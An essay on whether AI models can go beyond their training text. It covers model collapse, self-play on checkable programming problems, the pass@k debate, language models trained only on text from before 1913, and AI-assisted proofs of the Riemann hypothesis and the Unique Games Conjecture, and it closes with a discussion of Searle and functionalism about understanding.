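In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models degenerate when each new one learns only from text that the previous one wrote. They called this model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and what remains becomes more alike. They started with a small model and Wikipedia articles, and by the ninth generation, the model continued an opening about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

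The effect doesn't depend on neural networks. Suppose that 1 in 100 hamburger reviews mentions beetroot, a common topping in Australia. A very simple model learns only this proportion and writes 100 new reviews, each with a 0.01 chance of mentioning beetroot. The chance that none of them does is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

If that happens, the next model learns a proportion of zero, and beetroot never comes back. With better luck, two or three reviews mention it, so the proportion doesn't fall on average, but variety does. We can measure variety by the chance that only one of two randomly chosen reviews mentions beetroot, which is 2p(1 − p) if p is the proportion. Each round multiplies this by 0.99 on average, so after 500 rounds less than 1 per cent of the variety remains. By then, beetroot almost certainly appears in all the reviews or in none.

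Now suppose that each model learns from all the reviews so far, including the human ones. If there are already k batches, the new batch is only one part in k + 1 of the total, so its bad luck matters less each time. On average, the round multiplies the variety by

1 − 1/(100(k + 1)²).

These factors approach 1 so quickly that more than 99 per cent of the variety survives however many rounds there are.

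Research on real models supports the same conclusion. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* reports proofs that when synthetic data replaces all the old data in each generation, variety disappears however large the model is. Its June 2026 survey of the field also warns that languages with little written text may suffer first. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reports that several studies found that accumulating real and synthetic data prevents complete collapse. Shumailov and colleagues had already found much less damage when they kept a tenth of the original text.

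A model trained repeatedly on only its own writing collapses. This is poor evidence about understanding, because even the model in the beetroot example, which only counts, collapses. The problem is that nobody in the loop eats a hamburger or rejects a bad review. If something outside the model checked what it wrote, it might not collapse.

### Problems that a computer can mark

In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It needed no human games because the rules determine who has won. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a similar method in which a language model invents small programming problems and then tries to solve them.

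Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first item, turning 3, 5, 8 into 5, 3. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer. The model also gets a reward for proposing problems of suitable difficulty. It gets 0.75 for proposing a problem that it solves in a quarter of its attempts, and nothing for one that it always or never solves.

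The method uses no problems written by people, and the resulting model did better at programming and mathematics than similar models trained on tens of thousands of such problems. But it starts with a model that has already learned from a lot of human text and code. A network with random parameters would almost never write a program that ran, so there would be nothing to reward. People also designed the programming language and the computer that checks the answers.

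Researchers disagree about whether training with checkable answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the ones it already has. They often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt has a chance p of success, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Here is an invented example with two problems.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
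| Problem A, one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 16% | 45% |
| Average, 200 attempts | 99% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and overtook them. This suggests that training had mostly taught the models to choose solutions they could already find. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, and doubts that such training could draw advanced reasoning out of a model like GPT-2.

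In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems that would require new ways of reasoning. It argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the training problems, can take a model past this limit.

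Those who argue that training gives models new abilities object that pass@k can reward lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number below 1,000, for example, 1,000 random guesses have about a 63 per cent chance of including it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, training helped at every number of attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that both sides could be right about different stages of training, because a model first exploits solutions it already favours and may find better ones only later.

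The original model's success after many attempts is limited evidence about how much of its ability came from people. A language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write anything, including proofs that nobody has thought of, as would random typing. Even a solution that the model finds once in 200 attempts may be one that nobody has written down. The model needed human text to make the attempts, but the computer determined which one was right.

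### A library that stops in 1913

Engineers can train a model only on text written before a certain date, then test whether it works out something that people discovered later. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. The model did reasonably well on tests of language understanding, even though it was trained on about one two-hundredth as much text as SmolLM3.

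Keeping later text out of the training data takes care, since an old novel may come with a modern preface. Further training can also introduce later information, so when Luo and colleagues taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions, they used only answers made up of words found in historical documents. They then tested it on 2,344 historical events to measure its knowledge of the past and check for information from after its period. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents similar models trained on Polish from before 1918, and also describes Ranke-4B, a family of models whose training text stops at various dates between 1913 and 1946.

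Researchers often measure how poorly a model predicts a description of an event, using the same loss as in training. The loss should rise for events after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a model of classical Chinese, notes that this test needs a control model, presumably because later texts can also be harder to predict for other reasons.

A model trained on text up to 1913 can't be expected to know that a war began in 1914, so asking it about the war doesn't test its reasoning. Programming is a fairer test, because a model can learn some of it from examples. Nick Levine and colleagues showed a few Python programs to Talkie-1930, a model trained on text from before 1931, when there were no digital computers. It did far worse than models trained on modern text, and most of its correct programs were a single line or a small change to an example. But when shown a program that encoded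 a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The change is tiny, but it suggests some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. As Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports, he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. He would consider success a sign of artificial general intelligence.

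A system limited to what was known in 1911 would still have a good deal to build on. Physicists had special relativity, mathematicians had the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's law. Einstein had already calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory, general relativity, gave about 1.7, roughly twice as much, so a system that only repeated the best physics of 1911 would get the amount of bending wrong.

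Passing the test would be strong evidence that a model can go well beyond its sources, but failing would be weak evidence that it can't, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too. The date-limited models built so far are also far smaller, and trained on far less text, than the models that do advanced mathematics.

### Proving the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers models another way to go beyond their training text, which contains no solutions to open problems for them to copy. One such problem is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It states that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and is off by only 38,262.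 The hypothesis implies that the error stays comparably small however far one counts.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He started from a method Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by finding a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting a tenfold zero ten times. So if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

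Stepanov used derivatives to count how many times each of the polynomial's zeros was repeated, but whole numbers have no exact equivalent of derivatives. The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Accounts differ on who found the chain. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), which quotes Alpöge's announcement at length, credits him with steering the work towards the right setting and Claude with supplying the chain. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

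The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Anthropic's model consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof passes this check only if each step is valid, however convincing the text sounds. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled, that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct and that it proved the right statement.

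Much of this came from earlier human work. Riemann supplied the problem and Stepanov the method, and Alpöge had been preparing to work on the problem since he was a student. The code builds on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that people had spent years writing. People had also written the formal statement of the hypothesis, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) explain in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. But neither Stepanov's paper nor Mathlib contained the long chain of theta lifts, or any other way to finish the proof.

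### Unique games

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, needed less human guidance. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about puzzles like this one. Each guest at a dinner must order one of many dishes, and each rule links two guests so that whatever one of them orders, the other has exactly one permitted choice. If all the rules can be satisfied, the puzzle is easy, because one guest's order determines the order of everyone linked to that guest. But suppose that either 99 per cent of the rules can be satisfied or no more than 1 per cent can, and you only have to say which. The conjecture implies that, with enough dishes, even this is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

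Windows on Theory's *Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra had completed a proof of part of the conjecture, the version in which "nearly half" replaces "99 per cent". They and others had also worked out much of what would follow from the full conjecture. According to Quanta Magazine's *First Big Steps Toward Proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018), if the full conjecture is true, a standard technique called semidefinite programming would be the best approach to many different problems.

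OpenAI's model proved the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that the solutions took an average of three hours of computing. The prompt told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. Scott Aaronson reported in his October 2026 post "The Mathocalypse" that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

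This is stronger than what experts had said about an earlier result. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. A straight row of points gives n − 1 such pairs and a square grid about 2n, and OpenAI notes that for decades mathematicians had widely believed nothing could do much better than a rescaled grid. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the model had used known tools in an unexpected place and had not invented anything fundamentally new. But Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought that people had probably been held back by believing the conjecture. A model that only passed on expert opinion would have repeated that belief instead of disproving it.

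### Did anything grasp the proof?

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models only repeat their sources. Someone could still say that the proofs recombine what people had written, but the same is true of Stepanov's proof. If recombination includes new constructions that solve famous problems, it doesn't distinguish models from mathematicians.

In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis sets a higher standard than solving a conjecture. He says an AI would have to come up with groundbreaking conjectures of its own. Riemann and Khot, not a model, decided that these questions were worth asking, which limits what the two proofs show about creativity. It matters less for understanding, since students can understand a problem that their teacher set.

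A follower of Searle can accept that the proofs are correct and new, and still deny that Claude understands them. Lean's checker accepted 17 million lines without understanding any of them, because it only tests whether each step follows the rules. With unlimited time, the man in Searle's Chinese room could have carried out Claude's computation by hand and passed out the proof without knowing what a prime number is.

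People were in a slightly similar position. Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the steps Claude had worked out and said his description of them might make no sense. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, told the Associated Press (*Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026) that he didn't yet understand the proof and would have to do the work himself. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Fields medalist James Maynard was excited but found the result "slightly unsatisfying", noting that no human fully understood it yet.

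The proof challenges Searle's remark that a computer's apparent intentionality lies solely in the minds of its programmers and users, because some of its ideas were apparently not yet in any of those minds when it appeared. Searle's follower can answer that the proof was like a sum on a pocket calculator, which can be right before anyone has read it. On this view, people already understood in general what the symbols meant, and they could come to understand this particular arrangement of them later.

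Functionalists would reply that finding a proof is different from checking one. Lean's checker is given the steps, whereas Claude had to choose them. Claude could not have tried every possible route, so it needed some way to pick out the promising ones. To adapt Stepanov's proof, it had to find out which part failed for whole numbers, what that part did in the proof, and what could replace it. When a mathematician does this, we say she understands the proof. A functionalist will ask what more Claude would need to understand it, and what difference that addition would make.

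Researchers can test for understanding if it is an ability, such as explaining the idea or using it elsewhere, but neither a proof nor a test score can settle whether a model has a conscious experience of grasping the idea. There is already some evidence of the ability, because the same method proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which suggests that it did not depend on a fluke of the original problem. On the other hand, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, so the first version was more than 200 times longer than necessary. A person who wrote at such length might not have seen the point of the argument, but a machine has little reason to be brief. Tracing the features that were active while Claude found the key step, as researchers did for Dallas and Austin, would tell us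 more than the proof's length does.

The functionalist's case is stronger for mathematics than for physical objects such as hamburgers, because nobody has seen or touched a zero of the zeta function. Children may first learn numbers by counting apples, but no step of the proof depends on apples. A system that grasped only the relations between mathematical concepts would therefore miss very little.
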